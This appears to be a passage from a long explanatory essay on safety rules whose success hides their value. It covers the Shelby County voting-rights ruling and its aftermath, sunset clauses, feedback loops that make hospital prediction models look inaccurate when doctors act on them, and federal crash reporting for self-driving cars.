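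Much of the evidence concerned voting changes that the Justice Department had blocked. Between 1982 and 2006 it refused more than 700 as discriminatory. In 2001, for example, the mayor and all-white board of aldermen of Kilmichael, Mississippi, canceled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates entered. The department made Kilmichael hold the election, and voters chose the town's first Black mayor and three Black aldermen.

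### The majority's two arguments and Ginsburg's reply

Shelby County, Alabama, sued to end preclearance, and five of the nine justices agreed that it could not continue as it stood. Roberts argued that a law imposing "current burdens" must be justified by "current needs," and that the needs had changed. In 1965 Mississippi's voter registration rate was 63 percentage points higher for white residents than for Black residents. By 2004 it was about 4 points lower. In the 2012 election Black turnout exceeded white turnout in five of the six states that the Act had originally covered. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16 percent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

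Roberts also objected to the formula. Even if some places still needed supervision, he argued, Congress was choosing them based on whether they had used literacy tests 40 years earlier. The majority thought the Constitution required a current reason for treating Alabama differently from Ohio. Ginsburg objected in her dissent that Shelby County could hardly complain, since there had been recent voting discrimination there. Roberts replied that a driver stopped under a policy of stopping every redhead could still challenge the policy, even if his license had expired. The Supreme Court struck down only the formula and told Congress it could write another.

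Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the majority was treating the law's success as a reason to repeal it. She described a catch-22: if the law was working, Congress would find less discrimination and opponents would say the law was no longer needed, but if Congress found plenty, they could say it had failed. Preclearance was itself one of the "current conditions" in the covered places, so she compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

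Roberts replied that if defenders could attribute any clean record to deterrence, preclearance would be "effectively immune from scrutiny." Quiggin raised the same objection about the year 2000 repairs. The objection is fair and gives a reason to look for evidence about deterrence, but the majority used it to justify setting deterrence aside.

Roberts wrote that the improvements were largely due to the Act, so the majority did not make the simplest form of the mistake, which is to think the danger had been imaginary. But it needed the counterfactual incident rate, the amount of discrimination that would occur without preclearance, and it could not estimate that from registration and turnout under preclearance.

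### What the objections prove

Ginsburg cited 490 objections from 1965 to 1982 and 626 from 1982 to 2004, so the yearly average barely changed, from about 29 to about 28. The objection rate fell from 14.2 to 0.16 percent, which makes the danger seem to have almost vanished, but until the later years it fell mainly because covered places were submitting far more changes, most of them harmless.

Her count has a weakness too, because a 22-year total hides a late decline. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) cites 76 objections between 2000 and 2012, about six a year. Some of that decline came from a Supreme Court ruling in 2000 that the department could object to a redistricting plan only if its purpose or effect was to leave minority voters worse off than before. A plan that deliberately kept them as badly off as they already were could then pass, until Congress reversed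 the ruling in 2006.

A blocked change is good evidence that local officials would have made it, since they had already proposed it. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the burden of proof was on the applicant and the department could refuse a change without showing that it would have deprived anyone of a vote. However, Congress found that most objections included a finding of intentional discrimination. The objections also could not show that covered places were worse than others, because places that were not covered, such as Ohio, did not have to submit their changes for approval.

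For that comparison, Congress had a study of lawsuits under Section 2, which applied nationwide. Covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56 percent of the successful suits since 1982, nearly four times as many per person as elsewhere, even though preclearance had stopped some violations before anyone could sue. But Judge Stephen Williams, dissenting in the lower court, broke the figures down by state. The five worst uncovered states had worse records than eight of the covered ones, and two covered states, Arizona and Alaska, had no successful reported suits in 24 years.

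Between 1982 and 2006, covered places altered or withdrew more than 800 proposed voting changes, often after the department asked for more information. Those cases left a record, but the department never saw the proposals that a county attorney had talked the county out of submitting.

Researchers can still test for deterrence, which Roberts's objection overlooked. Komisarchik and White describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers sent local election officials questions about voting and compared the replies that people of different ethnicities received. The researchers found discrimination in the country as a whole but none in covered places, even though preclearance did not cover how officials answered questions. In a similar experiment after 2013, the formerly covered places no longer differed noticeably from the rest. Deterrence would produce this pattern, though two experiments can't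 settle how much preclearance deterred.

### Why the old formula weakened the case for renewal

Ginsburg argued that the formula's age did not matter because by 2006 Congress knew which places it covered and only had to decide whether each still belonged on the list. That would have been a reasonable approach, but Congress renewed the same list even though it had evidence that Alabama and Mississippi were much worse than Arizona and Alaska.

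Bailout was supposed to correct the list. It released places with clean records but could not add the uncovered states that had been losing lawsuits. Judge Williams said that a narrower formula, aimed at Alabama and a few others, "might be defensible." Congress kept a list that its own evidence didn't fully support, which gave opponents a way to defeat preclearance without showing that Alabama no longer needed it.

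The formula was hard to update because preclearance was meant to raise minority turnout. A formula based on recent turnout, similar to one in an amendment the House rejected in 2006, would release the places where preclearance was working. A better formula would count things that preclearance suppressed less completely, such as refused or withdrawn proposals and lost lawsuits. Bills in Congress since 2013 have taken roughly this approach, but none has become law.

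### Voting in the formerly covered places since 2013

The decision made it possible to see what states would do without federal review, which the justices had been unable to observe. Within 24 hours, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that federal review had blocked. North Carolina soon passed a package that required photo identification, cut early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2016 for targeting Black voters "with almost surgical precision," but only after three years of litigation.

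These cases fit a broader pattern. Komisarchik and White compared the nine fully covered states with the other states before and after 2013, and found that the ruling raised the share of covered states with a photo identification law by about 44 percentage points. So preclearance had been holding back at least one kind of law. The evidence on less visible practices, such as removing people from voter rolls, was mixed.

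The effect on voting itself was much smaller, and studies differ on whether there was one. Komisarchik and White used voter records up to 2020 and found no significant widening of the gaps in registration or turnout between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters. They also found that formerly covered areas were not significantly less likely to elect Black members of Congress. They argue that this is because the restrictions states can now impose are weak compared with a literacy test. In one study they cite, at most 0.31 percent of voters in Michigan and Florida voted without identification.

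*Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2023) compared census blocks where more than 11 percent of residents were Black with blocks that had no Black residents, in covered and uncovered counties, before and after the ruling. Turnout among registered voters fell by about one percentage point more in the blocks with more Black residents, and the difference was larger in counties with large Black and Hispanic populations. The results for Hispanic voters were less reliable. The data came from the 2020 voter rolls, so they left out anyone officials had removed earlier.

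*Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024), a Brennan Center study of nearly a billion voting records, gives the largest estimate. Between 2012 and 2022, the gap between white and Black turnout grew by 11 points in formerly covered counties and by 6 in similar counties elsewhere. The researchers attributed the 5-point difference to the ruling. The Brennan Center campaigns to restore preclearance, but the study used a serious method, weighting the comparison counties to resemble the covered ones.

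The weighting matters because Barack Obama's candidacy had raised Black turnout in 2008 and 2012. Once he was no longer on the ballot, the gap would have grown most in places with many Black voters, with or without preclearance. Brennan Center's *Racial Turnout Gap Grew in Jurisdictions Previously Covered* reports that the gap grew by 9 to 21 points between 2012 and 2020 in five of the six original states. That figure is much less useful because, without a comparison group, it doesn't separate the effect of losing preclearance from the effect of Obama's absence. The majority's reliance on 2012 turnout was also flawed, because his candidacy had narrowed the gap that year.

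The studies conflict less than they seem to. The Brennan Center found that the effect grew over time and was largest in 2022, after Komisarchik and White's data end. The average effect over all the elections after the ruling was about 2 points. Most plausibly, ending preclearance reduced Black turnout slightly at first and perhaps more later, though someone who trusts only the peer-reviewed null result could reasonably call the effect unproven. Even a 5-point effect would not come close to recreating the situation in 1965. The ban on literacy tests stayed in force and controlled the worst part of the hazard, much as deposit insurance kept protecting banks after parts of Glass-Steagall were repealed.

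The Brennan Center found that in counties that had once received an objection letter, the gap between white and Black turnout grew by an extra 1.8 points after the ruling. These counties may differ from others in ways that the researchers didn't measure. Still, blocked attempts at discriminatory changes appear to have indicated where lifting supervision would do the most harm, as Congress had assumed in 2006.

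### Where the law stands in 2026

Congress has not passed a new formula, so preclearance has been dormant since 2013. Roberts pointed out that year that Section 2 remained available everywhere. On April 29, 2026, the Court made Section 2 much harder to use. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that in *Louisiana v. Callais* the Court struck down, by 6 votes to 3, a Louisiana congressional map with a second majority-Black district and replaced the framework that courts had used for four decades in Section 2 challenges to district maps.

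Accounts of the decision differ. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) emphasizes that states may now draw districts with less regard to race. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) concludes that the ruling left Section 2 in place but "all but guts" the Act. NOTUS quotes Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which called the ruling part of a "now-completed demolition." *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) names state voting rights acts as one of the few remaining protections.

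The reassuring studies of the years after 2013 therefore describe places that had lost preclearance but still had a strong Section 2. They do not show that the same places would do as well without either, particularly in redistricting. Komisarchik and White cite research showing that new district maps in formerly covered areas did not reduce minority representation after 2013, but Section 2 lawsuits may have prevented a reduction.

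### How a sunset clause changes who has to win

Preclearance had an expiry date for 48 years and never expired. To see why that is common, it helps to look at what happens when a legislature does nothing:

| Type of law | If nobody acts | Who has to win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | It stays | Opponents |
| Law with a review clause | It stays, after an official reassessment | Opponents |
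| Law with a sunset clause | It ends | Supporters |

Passing a law in the US Congress requires the approval of both chambers, usually including 60 of 100 senators, and normally the president's signature. A sunset clause places that burden on the people who want to keep the law. In practice it also gives them the burden of proof, since a legislator who is unsure can decline to vote for renewal.

Shorter terms make a law more likely to lapse. Suppose each renewal has a 10 percent chance of failing for any reason, including a crowded calendar. A law with five-year terms needs four renewals to last 25 years, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A law with one 25-year term stays in force for the full term unless legislators repeal it, but they may never examine it in that time. Congress chose 25-year terms from 1982 onward, and in 2013 the government had to defend the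 law's use of 1972 data in court.

### How often laws lapse, and why

American states ran the largest trial of sunset clauses. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close on set dates unless legislators renewed them, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. In 1982 Common Cause, a citizens' group that had promoted the idea, found that legislatures had closed roughly one in five of the 1,500 or so agencies they had reviewed and changed about a third. Many of the closed agencies were minor boards. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney studied the results, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and seldom led them to close an important agency.

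Some occupational licenses do little to protect the public, but states rarely abolish them. The economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for occupations that a state had stopped licensing over a 40-year period and found only eight cases, including watchmakers. License holders have a strong reason to attend a sunset hearing, while customers who might save a few dollars on a watch repair stay home. Well-organized supporters can therefore keep a rule in place even when a sunset clause requires them to justify it.

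Congress has made other temporary measures permanent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it about 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to spend money lobbying for each extension, which helped legislators who were seeking donations.

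When an important law does lapse, the reason is often unrelated to whether it works. Federal security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals expired in July 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate on extending them. The House had just voted 409 to 1 for the extension. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors. The renewal had become a bargaining chip in a fight over which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board.

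### When an expiry date helps

The best argument for a sunset clause is that some rules outlive their purpose and nobody gets around to repealing them. The people a rule burdens may be scattered, and a legislator gains little by reopening an old law. An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep the rule. It also forces somebody to collect evidence, and without the 2007 deadline Congress probably would not have assembled 15,000 pages on voting discrimination. An expiry date can also help a rule to pass, because doubtful legislators will sometimes accept a five-year rule when they would reject a permanent one.

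The argument against expiry dates is that a rule that works prevents the incidents its supporters would cite when it comes up for renewal, while the people who pay for it can still cite this year's costs. Supporters of preclearance won renewal easily in 2006, but they had advantages that most safety rules lack: a log of blocked attempts, a famous history, and organized groups who remembered what had come before the rule.

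The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause should depend on whether it would be worse to lose a rule that is still needed or to keep one that isn't. An accidental lapse in watchmaker licensing does little harm, so a sunset clause is a sensible way to clear out old rules of that kind. A review clause is safer where a lapse could cause severe or irreversible harm, whether the law concerns voting, chemical plants or AI, although legislators can ignore the review.

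Either clause would work better if the legislature used the years before the deadline to create a comparison group. In 2006 Congress could have released the counties with no objections and no lost lawsuits, kept the rest under supervision, and compared the two groups a few years later. This would have put some voters at risk, since the Brennan Center found that the turnout gap grew after 2013 even in counties without an objection letter. But Congress would have had current evidence for its formula, and officials could have restored supervision in any county that returned to its old practices.

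## Hospital prediction models that look less accurate when doctors act on them

Hospitals use prediction models to identify patients who are about to become seriously ill, so that staff can treat them early. Like a vaccine mandate, such a model can prevent the events that would show it was needed. A legislature has to vote to repeal a mandate, but a hospital that routinely refits its model to recent records can remove the protection without anyone deciding to.

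Staff check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. One test is calibration, which means that if the model gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk, about 40 of them should fall ill. Another is discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who falls ill than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) described a system that continuously compares predictions with outcomes and warns technical staff when a model's performance slips.

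Both tests can mislead when doctors act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicts who will develop dangerously low blood pressure, a sign of septic shock, within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid. If the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, the record shows a high predicted risk and no event, just as it would after a false alarm.

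### How refitting can withdraw a treatment that works

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of septic shock. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 25 percent. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients develop septic shock instead of 40. The predicted risk now seems twice as high as it should be, so the hospital refits the model to the new records, and it predicts 20 percent for similar patients. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors leave the next 100 such patients untreated, and 40 develop it.

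The refitted model was right about the patients in its data, since 20 percent was their risk with treatment. But a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment, which is that patient's counterfactual incident rate. Everyone involved still knows that the treatment works, but the refitting procedure doesn't account for its effect.

If the hospital refits again, the prediction returns to 40 percent and the cycle repeats. On average, 30 of every 100 patients fall ill, compared with 20 if the hospital had kept the original model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proved that repeated refitting can make predictions alternate forever between two values, as here. The predictions can also settle at a value that matches the patients' risk after doctors act on it.

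Even when a model's predictions settle, they can lead doctors to undertreat. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, the prediction might settle at 30 percent. The patient then gets milder treatment than the 50 percent untreated risk calls for, and the risk stays at 30 percent, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

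### The 2019 argument and the reply

Researchers had recognized parts of this problem earlier. In 2016, Cheong-See and colleagues described a "treatment paradox" in prediction models for obstetrics. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the problem in general terms in an often-cited 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* They argued that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response. They proposed including the treatments in the model and continuing to monitor its performance.

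Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They agreed about the problem but thought this solution insufficient. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model that simply includes treatment as another variable may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. It could then raise the predicted risk of the patients whom doctors have just protected. Sperrin and colleagues wanted models to predict explicitly what would happen to a patient if nobody intervened, which requires methods for separating the effect of a treatment from the reasons doctors gave it.

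Six years later, the review by Balcarcel and colleagues found that few intensive care models took account of the treatments they prompt. It also described the opposite error, a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a model gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients above 10 percent. The excluded patients die, and when the model is refitted with the new data, it gives similar patients a zero percent chance. Better machines might have saved some of the excluded patients, but the hospital could not learn this from its records.

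### Good accuracy can accompany harm

Using an accurate prediction model can also harm patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumors, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

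Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow tumors and 100 have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast tumors survive six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

The paper also proves that if a model was well calibrated on the old records and remains so after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. A hospital that requires calibration to stay the same therefore rules out any well-calibrated model that would change outcomes. The proofs cover only a simple case, with a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that treated either everyone or no one before it used the model. Real hospitals are more complicated,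 but the simple case is enough to show that a reviewer can't tell whether patients are better off from accuracy after deployment alone.

### Evidence from hospitals

Simulations suggest that the effect could be large. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model that warns of deterioration on hospital wards and altered the patient records as if doctors had acted on its alerts. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and effective, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model seemed to rank patients backwards, because treatment had saved the patients it ranked highest.

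A 2023 simulation, described in University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, examined the effects of retraining models. According to HealthDay, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, its ability to correctly identify patients who will survive, after it was retrained once. Using one model can also distort the data used to build another. A mortality model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity when developers built it after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury.

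Field evidence is less direct. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a 2024 study of an academic hospital, compared patients just above and just below the score that triggered an alert. These patients are nearly equally sick, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the response to it. Alerts reduced the need to escalate care, though the study found no significant change in deaths. An ordinary accuracy check would have counted each prevented escalation as a mistake by the model.

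The refitting problem could affect Scotland's national score for predicting emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version of the score, developed using records of about 4.8 million people. Family doctors could already see the third version while those records accumulated. If they had helped the patients it flagged, the new version would underestimate those patients' risk. The developers raised this danger but did not measure how often it happened.

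They suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy. In the septic shock example, doctors would then see 40 percent instead of 20 and keep treating. However, the displayed risk could never fall below the old version's estimate, so doctors would go on treating a hazard even if better medicine had removed it.

A drop in accuracy can also be real. A 2021 independent evaluation criticized the Epic Sepsis Model, a model adopted by hundreds of US hospitals. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that findings like this may partly reflect successful treatment. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, instead attribute them to changes in patients, medical practice and record-keeping, and note that the accepted definition of sepsis changed in 2016. Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which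 explanation is right. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a 2025 study of a model for US veterans, names changes in patients and in how common the outcome is as the two main causes of declining accuracy. A successful model can itself make the outcome less common.

### Randomizing wards and hospitals

The most reliable way to find out whether a model helps is a cluster-randomized trial, which gives the model to some wards or hospitals at random and compares patients' outcomes with those in the rest. The wards or hospitals without the model also show how many patients fall ill when nobody sees its predictions. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reports that in one such trial mortality was 35.6 percent lower with an early-warning system called CONCERN. A benefit of that size would make many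 correct warnings look like false alarms in an ordinary accuracy check.

Randomizing whole wards also limits how much the alerts affect the care of patients in the control group. A doctor who sees alerts for only some patients may apply what they learn from the alerts to everyone, which would hide part of the benefit. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, a 2023 study of patients with kidney injury, tested for this and found no significant sign of it.

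The same trial shows why hospitals need a comparison group from the same period. Its combined measure of bad outcomes was 16.8 percent among similar patients in earlier records but 26.8 percent in the control group, apparently because patients were sicker during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital that only compared outcomes before and after it introduced the alerts might have blamed them for the increase.

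Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time developers may have replaced the model or doctors may have changed how they work. The results may also not apply to hospitals with different patients and routines. A stepped-wedge trial makes randomization easier to accept, because every ward eventually gets the model and chance decides only the order. This is similar to comparing states that repealed helmet laws at different times, except that those dates depended on politics. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial planned in South Korea by a team that includes employees of the system's vendor.

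### When a hospital may withhold a model

A trial shows whether a model helped at the time. To keep refitting it safely, a hospital can permanently withhold the predictions from a small random group, called a hold-out set, and refit only on those patients. It can't use untreated patients with high scores instead, because doctors may have had good reasons to think they would be fine.

In the septic shock example, suppose the hospital sees 1,000 such patients between refits and withholds the model from 50 of them. If those 50 get no treatment, about 20 fall ill instead of 10. The hospital then estimates the untreated risk at 40 percent, give or take about 14 points, so even the low end of that range is just above the 25 percent threshold. Withholding the model therefore causes about 10 extra illnesses, but it prevents a bad refit that would cause 200 among the next 1,000 patients.

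Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best size of a hold-out set for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was roughly 10,000, or 2.6 percent. Women in the hold-out set would still get aspirin if their doctors thought they needed it under ordinary guidelines. The paper's figures imply at most a few dozen extra cases in the hold-out set, compared with about 8,200 cases expected across all the pregnancies, though the calculation relied partly on synthetic data.

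They argue that withholding a model from a small hold-out set of patients can be more ethical than using it for everyone, because the harm is confined to those few patients, while a badly refitted model misjudges everyone. This is persuasive only if the hospital has to refit, since it can keep the old model and withhold nothing if the underlying risk isn't changing. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on a model, patients without it may be in danger or receive less attention.

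Withholding a model from some patients is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether it helps, or while a hospital can't yet supply it to every ward. After a trial has shown a benefit, withholding it is acceptable only if the possible harm is mild or reversible, ordinary care already catches most cases, and the group going without it is no larger than the estimate requires. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay as an example. A hospital shouldn't withhold a proven septic shock model just to keep its statistics unbiased.

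A smaller experiment may detect the feedback loop without measuring untreated risk precisely. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test that intervenes on a limited number of cases to check whether predictions are changing outcomes. Hospitals can also compare patients on either side of the alert threshold, as in the 2024 study. This comparison requires no withholding beyond the existing threshold, but it reveals the effect only for patients near it, and the sickest are usually far above it.

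### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

A different kind of model gives the doctor two figures, such as a 40 percent risk if the patient is untreated and a 20 percent risk if treated. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. Successful treatment doesn't make the first figure wrong, because that figure describes what would happen without treatment. Estimating both figures is difficult. The best data come from randomized trials of the treatment. With ordinary records, researchers must assume they know every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another, and they can't test that assumption.

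Ansari and colleagues use similar reasoning to correct the accuracy figures of an existing model. For patients who triggered an alert, they estimate the rate of illness without the model as:

observed rate − (model's effect on the overall rate / share of patients with an alert)

In the septic shock example, suppose the 100 high-risk patients are a tenth of the 1,000 on the wards. Preventing 20 cases lowers the overall rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40, and the model was right. In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. The method assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works.

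That second requirement can be abused. Suppose the true risk was only 20 percent and the treatment did nothing. A vendor who assumed that treatment halved the risk would apply the same correction and get 40 percent, so a model that predicted double the true risk would look perfectly accurate. Quiggin's objection to the defenders of the year 2000 repairs applies here too. The estimate of the treatment's effect must come from something other than the model's own record, preferably a trial.

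The easiest remedy is to record whether staff acted on each alert, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. Suppose a model predicted that 40 of 100 high-risk patients would fall ill, and only 20 did. Treatment can't explain most of that difference if staff acted on only five of the alerts, but it might if they acted on 95. These records can't show whether a treated patient would have stayed well anyway, and a doctor may not know whether an alert changed a decision. But a hospital can use them to decide when to investigate before refitting the model.

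### What regulators ask for

Regulators want models monitored after deployment, but they focus mostly on accuracy. Fosset and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects continuous local monitoring once a product is on the market. Manufacturers can also use a "predetermined change control plan" to describe future updates when they first apply for approval. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring in the FDA's guiding principles focused mostly on predictive performance, and that a European Medicines Agency paper recommended monitoring only predictive performance. According to Okunola, American and European authorities don't specify how to detect a decline.

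*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

More monitoring could make the problem worse if it covers only accuracy. A manufacturer following an approved plan might refit its model whenever calibration slips, and the refitted model could lead doctors to withdraw treatment from the patients it was helping. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned that the American approach could let such errors go unnoticed, while the European Union treated each update as a new score that needed approval. They also noted that in Britain, a score that prescribes a treatment counts as a medical device, so many developers there offer scores for information only. The rule discourages developers from specifying treatments, although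 a specified treatment is easier to account for when checking the model.

Fosset and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor patients' outcomes separately from the model's accuracy and decide in advance which warning signs should lead to a formal trial. If accuracy dropped, a hospital with such a plan would find out what doctors had done with the alerts before changing the model or switching it off.

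## Crash reporting for self-driving cars

A regulator of self-driving cars has to get most of its evidence from the companies that run them. In June 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, ordered those companies to record and report crashes. The order doesn't itself forbid anything dangerous, but it produces most of the public evidence on whether robotaxis are safe enough to need fewer rules.

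Before the order, the timely information NHTSA had about crashes was limited and inconsistent, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Some manufacturers filed quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but the reports didn't identify which vehicles had automated systems.

### What companies must report

The order covers self-driving cars, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave one out because the software handed control back at the last moment. An amendment in 2023 made some changes that the industry wanted. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) went further, and took effect on June 16, 2025:

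| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days for self-driving cars, no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash of a self-driving car | Monthly | Monthly, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle |
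| No crashes that month | Company confirms this | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order lasts three years from April 24, 2025, so it will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. It also needs separate approval under a federal paperwork law, which says that nobody has to answer an agency's request for information that lacks this approval. The last approval dated from March 2023 and covered three years, and NHTSA published its notice seeking another on March 4, 2026, shortly before that approval ran out. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation.

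### Why NHTSA narrowed the order

NHTSA loosened the order, though early in 2025 some people had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's chief counsel, quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), said companies could "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process."

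NHTSA's detailed reasons, in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, are mostly practical. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Two or three companies sometimes had to report the same crash, which confused investigators. The savings from the changes are small, though. NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. At its figure of $126 an hour, the whole industry spends about $2.4 million a year on reports and saves at most $1.5 million.

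The new damage threshold is reasonable for most crashes, as the case of the robotaxi developer Avride suggests. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes, only one of which caused an injury, which was minor. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and hit stationary objects. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and by August Avride had recalled 223 vehicles. Companies must still report crashes like these, however slight the damage, because the self-driving car hit something. But if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and another car bumps it gently from behind, the company may no longer have to report it, even though a series of such bumps could reveal a fault.

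Without the monthly confirmation, a missing report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

NHTSA received 14 comments on continuing the order, most of them supportive. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*, for example, backs a three-year extension. Commenters also asked for near misses, total mileage and independent checks of the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects all three, mainly because of the extra work. Near misses could give earlier warning than crashes, but NHTSA's objection to collecting them is reasonable, since a car in city traffic brakes to avoid something many times a day and somebody would have to decide which of those events matter.

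The refusal to collect mileage is harder to defend. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to the distance its cars drove, but outsiders can't check that without the mileage. NHTSA answers that the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. That fairly describes the order's purpose, but a monthly mileage total would take very little effort to report, and without it a later reviewer can't calculate a crash rate.

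Researchers can still learn something from reports without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between self-driving and human-driven cars, but this comparison can't show which group crashes more often. IIHS, an insurer-funded research group, judged the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of self-driving cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

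### How many miles without a death are enough

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of such a record is e^(−*rn*), from the same Poisson formula that applies to quiet years under a safety rule. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

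A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate of up to about 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to match human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Setting the upper limit equal to that rate gives:

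*n* = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

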